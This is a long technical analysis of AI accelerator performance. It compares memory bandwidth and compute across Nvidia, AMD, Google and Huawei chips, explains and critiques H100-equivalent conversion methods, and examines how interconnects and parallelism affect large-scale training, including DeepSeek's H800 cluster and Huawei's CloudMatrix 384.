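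In Nvidia's own MLPerf tests, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than the H100 at the same 700 watts. Bandwidth accounts for only part of this gain, because the model also fits in one H200's memory, so the chips no longer have to share the work and exchange results. Nvidia reports that the H200 was then compute-bound. Raising its power to 1,000 watts increased its advantage over the H100 to 43–45%. In training tests, Nvidia measured a 14% gain for fine-tuning the same model and a 47% gain for training a graph neural network, which learns from networks of linked items. The 47% gain is more than the bandwidth increase alone can explain.

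Faster memory also uses power that the processor could otherwise use. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) measured memory power of up to 120 watts on the H100 and 220 watts on the H200. At the same power limit, the H100 was slightly faster on compute-bound work. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, the H100 pretrained Llama 3 8B 9% faster than the H200 when both chips were capped at 200 watts. An owner short of electricity may therefore gain nothing from the faster memory.

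In reinforcement learning, faster memory can save as much time as a large increase in arithmetic speed. If all the generation in the 3,135-second step that *TAILROLL* timed was memory-bound and everything else was compute-bound, the H200's 43% higher bandwidth than the H100's would save about 590 seconds. Doubling the H100's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would save about the same. Both savings are upper limits, since scheduling delays would remain.

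### The H20: little arithmetic and fast memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay under export limits on processing performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls it a degraded H200 and puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's. Nvidia cut memory bandwidth much less, and the H20's 4 TB/s is about 19% more than the H100's.

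In compute-bound pretraining, the H20 therefore reaches at most 15% of an H100's speed. In generation, its theoretical speed is higher than the H100's. For the 8-billion-parameter model writing one answer, the H20's ceiling is 250 tokens a second, compared with 210 for the H100. With 64 answers of about 4,000 tokens, the intensity of 23 FLOP per byte is still below the H20's corner of 37, so the H20 keeps its 19% lead. Khan and colleagues call it highly competitive on price for some inference work.

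Under the same assumptions, the reinforcement-learning step on H20s takes about 1,630 seconds for generation and 7,900 seconds for the rest, which in total is three times as long as on H100s. A developer with both chips would do better to generate on the H20s and train on the H100s. An H100-equivalent count gives the H20 a weight of 0.15 for every job, so some indices also weight chips by memory.

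An H200 can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as an H20 but has only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Replacing H20 exports with the same number of H200s would therefore increase a buyer's pretraining capacity far more than its capacity to generate text.

### Advertised and sustained bandwidth

All these ceilings use the bandwidth on the data sheet, and chips often get much less. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one answer at a time on four Nvidia chips. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 2,000 tokens of context, were:

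| Chip | Advertised, GB/s | Share achieved | Achieved, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 81% | 243 |
| L40S | 864 | 72% | 625 |
| A100 | 2,039 | 31% | 634 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 27% | 905 |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's advertised bandwidth but achieved less than four times the L4's measured bandwidth. Part of the reason is that the server's main processor has to launch every small calculation on the chip, which takes about as long on a fast chip as on a slow one. When Chen recorded the launches once and replayed them as a single unit, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. Even then, the H100 reached only about a third of its advertised bandwidth. *RPU* (2026) measured 32% when several H100s shared the generation work, and found that the chip reaches full bandwidth only when a calculation accesses more than about 1 GB, which is far larger than most of a model's matrices.

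These tests generated one answer at a time or used small batches, where overheads have the largest effect. Large batches should come closer to the data sheet's figures. But if launch delays rather than HBM bandwidth limit speed, the H20's 19% lead over the H100 could shrink or disappear.

The shortfall affects pretraining less. The 4,096-token multiplication needs only 22% of the H100's advertised bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, so a third of that rate would be enough. In *MLSYS·IM*, Reddi (2026) recommends using achievable bandwidth instead of peak bandwidth in the roofline formula, which loses some detail but better indicates which limit applies.

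### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the peak FLOP/s of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years. At those rates, peak FLOP/s grows roughly 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth 5-fold. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that 64-bit FLOP/s on Nvidia chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) finds that peak compute rose 60,000-fold in 20 years while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold. Part of the growth in AI FLOP/s came from lower-precision number formats, which also need fewer bytes, so the size of the gap depends on the format.

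From the A100 of 2020 to the B200, BF16 compute grew about 7-fold and HBM bandwidth about 4-fold, according to Patel and Singh, but nearly all of that difference arose between the A100 and the H100. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's BF16 peak and 2.4 times its bandwidth. Since the H100, only peak compute in the newer 4-bit formats has grown much faster than bandwidth. The GB300's ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth is 1,875 FLOP per byte in NVFP4, three times its ratio in FP8.

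Closing the gap with more HBM is expensive. Ma and Patterson estimate that the price per unit of HBM bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary server memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. US controls on HBM exports to China, in force since December 2024, also limit how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

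## How are different chips converted into H100-equivalents?

Chips that differ in speed, number formats and memory are usually converted into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI uses dense peaks, in either FP8 or INT8. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

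Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because most readers find a count of familiar chips more meaningful than operations per second. It compares chips by peak 8-bit performance because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common in inference and in training at the major labs. Other bit widths would sometimes give different ratios, but Epoch AI argues that the choice rarely matters because peak performance usually doubles when the bit width halves.

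It also calls the measure an imperfect proxy. In a separate study of performance per dollar, Epoch AI lists factors that make a chip's real speed differ from its data sheet: software support, model design, workload shape, the rack, the network, and memory and link bandwidth. That study weights chips by total processing performance (TPP) instead of 8-bit operations, so Epoch AI itself uses two different conversion methods.

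The conversion weights are also approximate. Epoch AI gives Blackwell chips the specifications of the GB200 and GB300. The versions for eight-chip servers have 10% lower peak performance, so a fleet of B300s counts as about 11% more H100-equivalents than its own specifications would give.

### Four weights for the same chips

The table shows how many H100s one chip of each type equals by peak 8-bit performance, peak BF16 performance, TPP (in whichever format gives the highest figure) or memory bandwidth. The Google and Huawei rows use the companies' published specifications.

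| Chip | 8-bit | BF16 | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 | 2.39 |

The 8-bit and BF16 columns are identical, which supports Epoch AI's argument about bit widths. TPP differs only for the GB300, because its 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. Switching from 8-bit operations to TPP doesn't change how the chips rank, but it can reverse how their owners rank. For example, a company with 1.5 million TPUv7s has 3.5 million H100e by either measure, while a company with 1 million GB300s has 2.5 million by 8-bit operations and 3.8 million by TPP.

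Memory bandwidth changes the order of the chips too. The H20 is last in the first three columns but ahead of both the 910C and the H100 in the fourth. The order also reverses for two chips that Washington considered for export to China. The B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market with about half the GB300's peak, comes to about 1.3 H100e, more than the H200, but McGuire points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth. The US government approved the H200 and declined to approve the B30A.

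The weight also affects which chip looks like the best value. Epoch AI's TPP-based estimate for 2025 puts the H20's performance per dollar at about 0.32 times the H100's, and the GB300's at 2.33 times. At the same prices, the H20 gave about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 about 1.5 times. A buyer who mostly generates text could reasonably prefer the H20 for its memory bandwidth, even though it looks worst on TPP.

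### AMD's MI300X: paper weight and measured weight

All four weights come from data sheets, and AMD's MI300X shows how far measured performance can differ from a data sheet. The chip, released in late 2023, has a third more peak FLOP/s than the H100 and 58% more memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing it for SemiAnalysis, with help from AMD's engineers. They began with matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta used to train Llama 70B, repeating each one 200 times and clearing the cache between runs.

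| TFLOP/s | H100 | MI300X | MI300X ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, data sheet | 989 | 1,307 | 1.32 |
| BF16, measured | 720 | 620 | 0.86 |
| FP8, data sheet | 1,979 | 2,615 | 1.32 |
| FP8, measured | 1,280 | 990 | 0.77 |

The H100 reached 73% of its peak in BF16, while the MI300X reached only 47%. The MI300X was running custom software that an AMD principal engineer had built by hand. It was even slower with the software that ordinary customers could download.

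Much of the shortfall came from software. AMD had two libraries for matrix multiplication, and for months one of the most common commands in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for training models, called the slower one. A rival benchmark showed the MI300X close to the H100, but it left data in the cache between runs and reported the best result instead of the average. Even a measured weight therefore depends on how the benchmark is run.

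Patel and colleagues then trained four models, each either small or a cut-down version of a larger one, on MI300X servers and on H100 servers. With AMD's custom build from November 2024, the MI300X was slower than the H100 on all four in BF16, in the worst cases by a factor of more than 2.5. With an experimental build that AMD supplied from 21 December, the MI300X was faster on both Llama models, but still slower on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT model and slightly slower on Mistral 7B, which uses a less common form of attention. The MI300X's measured value therefore ranged from under 0.4 to over 1 H100-equivalent, depending on the model and the software. When two servers trained the same model together, the H100 was 10–25% faster, and Patel and colleagues expected the gap to grow with more servers.

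One argument for judging AMD chips by their public software is that almost nobody installs an experimental build. Public software is a fair test of what a typical customer gets, but a large lab with its own engineers may get more performance from the same chip.

AMD's software has improved since then. In June 2025 the company submitted results to MLPerf's training benchmarks for the first time. It reported that its MI325X, which has the same peak FLOP/s as the MI300X but faster memory, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B up to 8% faster than Nvidia's H200. The MI325X's peak FLOP/s is 32% higher than the H200's, so counting AMD's chips by peak FLOP/s probably still overstates their training capacity, though by much less than in 2024.

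### Two weights for the Ascend 910C

Huawei's Ascend 910C matters more for comparisons between countries, and analysts count it as either 76% or 60% of an H100. The higher weight matches Huawei's disclosed peaks of 752 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,504 in INT8, each 76% of the H100's figure. McGuire attributes the lower weight to researchers at DeepSeek.

The 0.76 is the ratio of the 910C's maximum speed to the H100's, while the 60% compares what the two chips achieved in practice. When the 60% figure circulated in early 2025, it referred to inference, although McGuire uses it in an argument about training. He also says the H100 is 60% better than the 910C, which would put the 910C at 62.5% of the H100. If 60% is right, the fraction of its peak that the 910C achieved was about four-fifths of the fraction the H100 achieved. The 60% is also well below the 910C's memory-bandwidth weight of 0.96, so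 slow memory can't be the whole explanation.

Neither figure is a good weight for training in FP8. The 910C has no native FP8 units (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*), and DeepSeek has run its models on the chip by converting them to INT8. A developer who trains in BF16 on the 910C and in FP8 on the H100 has 752 TFLOP/s per 910C and 1,979 TFLOP/s per H100, which gives the 910C a weight of 0.38.

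Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950, supports FP8. The 950DT's peak in that format is roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s, about a fifth of the GB300's. That makes it 0.5 H100e, down from the 910C's 0.76. McGuire takes the new chips' lower TPP as a sign that Huawei's best hardware is getting worse. For FP8 training, though, the 950DT's peak is a third higher than the 910C's in BF16. McGuire is right about the total number of bits the chips can process, but a lab that trains in FP8 would not necessarily be better off with the older chip.

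Cunningham's article was prompted by a leaked investor call in July 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio against an engineering model and got a different answer for each use. One GB300 is worth:

- about two 950DTs in memory capacity and bandwidth
- about three to five Ascend chips in raw compute or in delivered inference
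- about eight to ten Ascend chips in delivered training of large models.

A GB300 has 3.3 times the peak 8-bit throughput of a 910C. If the GB300 delivers its full 2.5 H100e in training, the 910C delivers only 0.25 to 0.32 H100e by Cunningham's ratio. This figure is modelled, not measured, and depends on assumptions about utilization and lost time on Huawei's clusters.

Because of those assumptions, using the ratio as an H100e weight can lead to double-counting. Cunningham's eight-to-ten ratio already includes time lost to communication, failures and recovery, so an analyst who weights a 910C at 0.3 and then multiplies by the low utilization of Huawei clusters subtracts the same losses twice. The DeepSeek figure has a milder version of the problem because it already includes some of the difference in how well the two chips use their peak performance. A full utilization adjustment therefore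 suits only weights based on peak specifications, because measured weights already include at least some of those losses.

### Epoch AI's index for inference

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a different way to convert between chips for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, then divides by what a GB300 can serve to give a figure in GB300-equivalents. The workload is agentic, meaning that the model works through a task in many steps and carries a long record of what it has done.

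The capacity of a chip depends on two quantities, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) sets out in its account of the index:

Tokens per second per chip = requests served at once per chip × tokens per second for each request

Serving more requests at once usually slows each one down. In MLPerf results from November 2026, a system from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, produced 804 tokens a second for five simultaneous requests, or 161 per request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per request. Total output was 61 times as high, but each request ran at a fifth of the speed, so an inference weight means little without a stated response speed.

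On the index's workload, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit performance and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Much of the difference can come from the amount of memory. In a simplified example, a model's parameters take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for the key-value caches of conversations in progress. A server with eight B300s has about 2,140 GB of usable memory, which leaves about 1,640 GB, so it can hold nearly 12 times as many conversations.

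To write the next token in every conversation, the chips have to read the parameters and all the caches once. At full bandwidth that takes 24 milliseconds on the H100 server, which gives each user up to 42 tokens a second, and 33 milliseconds on the B300 server, which gives each user up to 30. The B300 server handles 12 times as many conversations at 71% of the speed, so it produces more than eight times as many tokens, although no single specification on the data sheet improved by more than a factor of 3.4.

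The rack also increases a chip's estimated capacity. Li's index rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both use Blackwell Ultra processors. A rack can store one copy of a large model across 72 chips, while the servers need one copy for every eight chips. The rack's fast links also let chips exchange intermediate results with less waiting.

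Measurements on real systems support this. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's submission reached 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. That ratio is larger than Li's estimate, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100, but it comes from one test with one model on Nvidia's own systems.

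Agentic work also depends heavily on the rest of the system. SemiAnalysis explains that successive requests in an agent's session share most of their text, so keeping the caches and sending each request to the machine that holds them saves a great deal of work. WEKA, which sells storage, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested this on eight B300s with 512 active coding sessions. The H100e count was the same with and without shared storage for the caches, but Nexithon Technologies reports that adding the storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold over using HBM alone. Without it, 60% of the prompt-reading work repeated earlier work.

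### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li also combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If each chip's score stays the same over the year, the difference can only come from a change in the mix of chips.

A stock of only H100s and GB300s shows how this works. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e but does the inference work of 25 H100s, so GB300s provide 10 times as much inference capacity per H100e as H100s do. If GB300s rise from 30% to 62% of the 8-bit total, average inference capacity per H100e rises 77%, from 3.7 to 6.6. Combined with 2.6-fold growth in compute, this increases total inference capacity 4.6-fold. The real stock contains many other chips, but its mix was shifting in the same direction. Epoch AI estimated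 that the world had 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, together roughly 40% of all AI compute by FLOP/s, and newer chips have made up most sales since.

The 4.6-fold figure therefore describes agentic inference and would be a poor guide to growth in training capacity. In pretraining, a GB300's advantage over an H100 is closer to the 2.5-fold ratio of their 8-bit peaks than to 25-fold, though it is somewhat more than 2.5-fold if 4-bit arithmetic helps.

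### Is there a comparable index for training?

No comparable benchmark for training seems to cover the same range of chips. MLPerf Training comes closest. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so its results reflect any slowdown in learning caused by the number format or batch size. But companies choose whether to enter, the systems differ in size, and Patel and colleagues found that companies tune their entries in ways ordinary users would not. They think the most accurate test would be to run a medium-sized AI startup's private training code on 512 to 1,024 chips of each type. That would be expensive, and the result would apply to a cluster of that size.

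Existing data are enough for a rough version on paper. Suppose an H100 spends a share *g* of a job's time limited by memory bandwidth and the rest limited by arithmetic. Another chip's weight for that job is:

Training weight = 1 ÷ (g ÷ memory-bandwidth weight + (1 − g) ÷ arithmetic weight)

For ideal pretraining, *g* is zero and the weight is the ordinary H100e. For the reinforcement-learning step that *TAILROLL* timed, where generation took 62% of the time, treating all of the generation as memory-bound gives these weights:

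| Chip | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2.44 |

The H20's weight more than doubles. The weights of the TPUv7 and GB300 barely change because their memory bandwidth improved nearly as much as their arithmetic speed. The formula leaves out memory capacity, software and the network, which accounted for the largest gaps in this section. A usable index would need measured values for all three, and the network's contribution would depend on cluster size.

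### Can one unit cover every kind of chip?

Some chips are built very differently from the H100. Groq's first inference chip has no HBM and keeps everything in 230 MB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s. It can do 750 trillion INT8 operations a second or 188 trillion in 16-bit floating point. Its H100e weight is 0.38 by the 8-bit peak, 0.19 by the 16-bit peak, 24 by memory bandwidth and 0.003 by memory capacity. A model that takes up 8 GB needs 35 of these chips just to store its parameters, but they can generate text for a single user much faster than an H100 can.

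Cerebras is an even odder case. It builds one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, which normally yields dozens of large chips. The third generation has about 6,300 times the H100's memory bandwidth, because the memory is on the wafer, but only a little over half the memory capacity. An analyst could therefore justify counting it as anything from about half an H100 to thousands, depending on which specification they compare.

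Critics argue that no choice of weights can fix this, because the chips are good at different jobs. They say an H100e total for a mixed fleet adds up chips that can't replace one another. Agents make the problem worse. *Heterogeneous Computing*, a 2026 paper on inference for agents, finds that the arithmetic needed per byte of memory bandwidth or capacity varies substantially with the task and the model, and therefore recommends mixing several kinds of hardware.

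Epoch AI avoids the hardest cases by leaving Groq and Cerebras out of its sales data, along with Intel's Gaudi and Tesla's Dojo. This keeps the unit meaningful for the remaining chips, most of which do similar matrix arithmetic and use HBM. However, a company's H100e total leaves out any chips of the excluded kinds that it owns.

Defenders of H100e can argue that a crude unit is good enough to rank holders when the differences are large. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. To reverse that ranking, the weight for Huawei's chips would have to be 14 times too low, and measurements of the 910C suggest that it is too high. Trends over time are just as robust. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of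 2023. The power of its fleet, which doesn't depend on the choice of number format, rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

H100e is good enough to compare capacity for training on similar chips. The corrections for the MI300X and the 910C are mostly less than a factor of three, so a company with a tenfold lead in H100e is still ahead after them. H100e is much less reliable for inference. A company with 400,000 H100s has twice the H100e of a company with 80,000 GB300s (about 200,000 H100e), but by Li's index, the company with the GB300s could serve five times as many agents.

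## When can many chips work as one training machine?

H100-equivalent weights compare chips one at a time, but training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB in BF16, and the FP32 master copy and optimizer state add about 1.2 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so training needs at least 18 of them to hold one copy of the model. Developers therefore have to split the model, as well as the training text, across chips, and the chips' combined peak FLOP/s is of little use if the links between them are slow.

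Two kinds of network connect the chips. The faster one links chips within a group called a scale-up domain. In an H100 server, this domain has eight chips, and Nvidia's NVLink gives each chip 450 GB/s in each direction. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects these domains into a cluster at about 50 GB/s per chip.

### Four ways to split a model

Large training runs usually combine several of these methods:

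- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own text. The groups exchange gradients once per step.
- Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different chips. Each stage passes its results to the next, and gradients come back the other way. Chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and engineers call these gaps bubbles.
- Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into pieces, so that several chips work on the same layer for the same token. About twice per layer, they have to add up their partial results before any of them can continue.
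- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. In each layer, every token travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

Between layers, DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a list of about 7,000 numbers, or 14 KB in BF16. Sending each token to nine experts in FP8 and returning the results in BF16 moves 189 KB per layer, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The table compares this with pipeline and tensor traffic in a dense model that has the same width and 588 million parameters per layer. All figures are for one token in the forward pass and assume the arithmetic runs at the H100's peak BF16 rate.

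| Split | Data moved | Time at 450 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, four layers per chip | 14 KB | 0.03 µs | 0.28 µs | 4.8 µs |
| Tensor, one layer on eight chips | 49 KB | 0.11 µs | 0.98 µs | 0.15 µs |
| Expert, one layer | 189 KB | 0.42 µs | 3.8 µs | 1.4 µs |

A pipeline stage can use the slow network, because the transfer takes 6% as long as the arithmetic and the chip can work on other tokens meanwhile. Tensor traffic there would take more than six times as long as the arithmetic, and little of that wait can overlap with useful work because each chip needs the sum before it can start the next operation. Expert traffic would take nearly three times as long as the arithmetic. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), this is why many developers keep tensor and expert groups inside a single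 server.

Expert traffic also gets harder to manage as the group grows. *Piper* (2026) reports training a model with 128 experts on 512 GPUs at 39 TFLOP/s per GPU. With 256 experts on 1,024 GPUs, the rate fell to 33 TFLOP/s per GPU, 73% of the rate on 64 GPUs, even with a pipeline split added to reduce delays.

### One gradient exchange

Data parallelism communicates least often, so it is the usual choice for the slowest links. Reddi gives a formula for the time that N copies of a model need to average their gradients:

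Exchange time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × (gradient bytes per chip ÷ link speed) + 2 × (N − 1) × delay per message

The factor of 2 is there because the chips first add up the gradients and then distribute the total.

Suppose 1,024 H100s train the 100-billion-parameter model on batches of one million tokens, with 64 chips for each copy of the model. That makes 16 copies, and each chip holds 3.1 GB of gradients in BF16. Exchanging these gradients between copies at 50 GB/s takes 0.117 seconds, and message delays of a few microseconds add almost nothing. The arithmetic for each training step takes 1.48 seconds if the chips run at 40% of their BF16 peak. If the exchange started only after the arithmetic finished, it would make the step 8% longer.

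Most of the exchange can overlap with the arithmetic. The backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the step, produces the last layers' gradients first, so the chips can send those while they compute the rest. If they send the gradients in ten portions, the tenth is ready only when the backward pass ends, so the 0.012 seconds it takes to send makes the step 0.8% longer.

With ten times as many chips and the same batch, the arithmetic takes only 0.148 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.124 seconds. The backward pass is too short to overlap with the whole exchange, so about 0.035 seconds of it are left over, making the step 24% longer than the arithmetic alone. A bigger batch would restore the balance, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that returns diminish sharply beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size. A developer therefore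 can't add chips to a run indefinitely, even when every link works at full speed.

### The H800: the H100's arithmetic with slower links

To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, from the H100's 900 GB/s. The two chips have the same peak 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, so an H100e count gives each a weight of 1. But in the tensor example above, sending data over the H800's links would take 0.25 microseconds per token per layer, longer than the arithmetic.

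DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 16 pipeline stages, with experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers. One such arrangement takes up 1,024 chips, so the cluster had room for two. The engineers adapted to the hardware in several ways:

- They avoided tensor parallelism in training. That required saving memory elsewhere, for instance by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.
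- They restricted which experts a token could use. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, and if these sat in eight different servers, it would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and let NVLink pass it on to the right chips inside each one.
- They sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved the outgoing traffic.
- They overlapped communication with arithmetic. Expert traffic between servers still took about as long as the computation, so without overlap a step might have taken twice as long. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule feeds text into the pipeline from both ends and computes on one batch while data for another is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this can hide the expert and pipeline traffic completely.

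DualPipe needs two copies of the parameters in memory. The engineers also wrote their communication routines partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. During training, up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks handled communication, leaving fewer for arithmetic. Losing 15% of the blocks would put the H800 at about 0.85 H100e for this run if arithmetic were the only limit.

The export rules explain only part of that engineering work, because an H100 cluster would have sent its expert traffic between servers over the same InfiniBand and needed much of it too. Without an H100 run of the same model, nobody can say how much the slower NVLink hindered training. Still, DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, so the rules made training less efficient and more laborious but didn't prevent it.

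Zhao and colleagues explain that their two-layer network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints kept the actual cluster to just over two thousand.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's Ascend 910C performs fewer operations per second than Nvidia's best chips, so Huawei connects many more of them in one scale-up domain. The CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with switches. Zuo and colleagues report that a chip's bandwidth to another server is less than 3% below its bandwidth within its own server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. A developer can therefore spread a tensor-parallel or expert-parallel group across all 384 chips. A separate, slower network connects CloudMatrix systems to each other.

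*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips in one domain. The table also uses figures from *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* by leonliao.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| BF16 peak, PFLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM, TB | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
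| Scale-up bandwidth, TB/s | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

(One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. The 910C's data-sheet peak gives 289 PFLOP/s, slightly less than the rounded 300.)

Each Ascend has only about 350 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth, against 900 GB/s for a GB200, but it has about 30% more bandwidth per unit of BF16 compute. That ratio determines how long chips wait for one another, so on paper the CloudMatrix is both larger and better balanced for tensor and expert parallelism.

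The 910C system loses its lead in peak arithmetic speed when a developer trains in FP8. The NVL72's peak doubles to 360 PFLOP/s in that format, while the 910C must still use BF16. The Nvidia rack is then about 20% faster at peak, with less than a fifth as many chips.

The CloudMatrix needs more than twice as much power as the NVL72 for the same BF16 peak. With 100 megawatts for the systems alone, an owner could run about 179 CloudMatrix systems, with a combined peak of 54,000 PFLOP/s, or about 690 NVL72 racks, with 124,000 PFLOP/s. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters less in China, where power is abundant and advanced chips are scarce. But each CloudMatrix also uses 384 weak chips. Connecting them well can raise the share of their peak that a training run can use, but it can't raise the peak itself, so a shortage of chips still limits a country's computing capacity.

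The size also makes the system more complex, because links that span 16 racks have to be optical. Each CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, most of them for the scale-up network. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip H100 domain in 2022 but never put it into production, because the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei scheduled a larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026, with up to 8,192 chips in one domain and a planned FP8 peak of 8,000 PFLOP/s.

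### What a large domain repairs

The best public evidence comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a CloudMatrix 384. The post-training consisted of further learning from text and worked examples, so its steps resemble those of pretraining. Using openly published training settings, the team measured how the chips spent their time:

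| Activity | Share of device time |
|---|---|
| Computation | 47.8% |
| Tensor and data traffic | 25.2% |
| Pipeline traffic, including waiting | 19.2% |
| Expert traffic | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |

Expert traffic took as long as the computation in DeepSeek's H800 cluster, but here it added little time. That is consistent with the table of transfer times for a fast domain, although the models and software differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. The team decided against a DualPipe-style schedule because it would have used scarce memory to hide a delay that was already small.

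Communication still took more than half the time. Each Ascend processor (a 910C contains two) had only 64 GB of memory, so fitting the model in required a four-way tensor split, which generates a lot of traffic. Much of the pipeline time was spent waiting because work was divided unevenly between stages. Computation was also slow. Routines for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some earlier tokens, took about a quarter of the computing time, most of it spent moving data. Better splits and rewritten routines raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% on the same hardware. The large domain made fast training possible, but these software changes accounted for nearly two-thirds of the final speed.

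A large domain also doesn't speed up traffic that leaves it. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the bandwidth between Huawei's supernodes, its term for these domains, at about a tenth of the bandwidth inside one. A run on 10,000 chips needs 27 CloudMatrix systems, so its data or pipeline traffic has to cross the slow links. The paper's software bundles gradients into fewer, larger messages for those links and lets the backward pass continue without waiting for them. In a run with a 505-billion-parameter model, exchanging parameters and gradients took 2.9% of each step. But that run used 384 chips, the number in a single supernode, so the result is weak evidence of how the software performs over the slow links.

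Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a larger Ascend run, with an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, so a weak chip doesn't rule out training at that scale.

### The largest cluster and the total

Suppose two companies have the same installed capacity of 200,000 H100s each. One has them in a single cluster, and the other has 20 separate clusters of 10,000. If training gets 35% of the 8-bit peak, the first company would need 42 days to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 4's training took. A single cluster of the second company would need about 2.3 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

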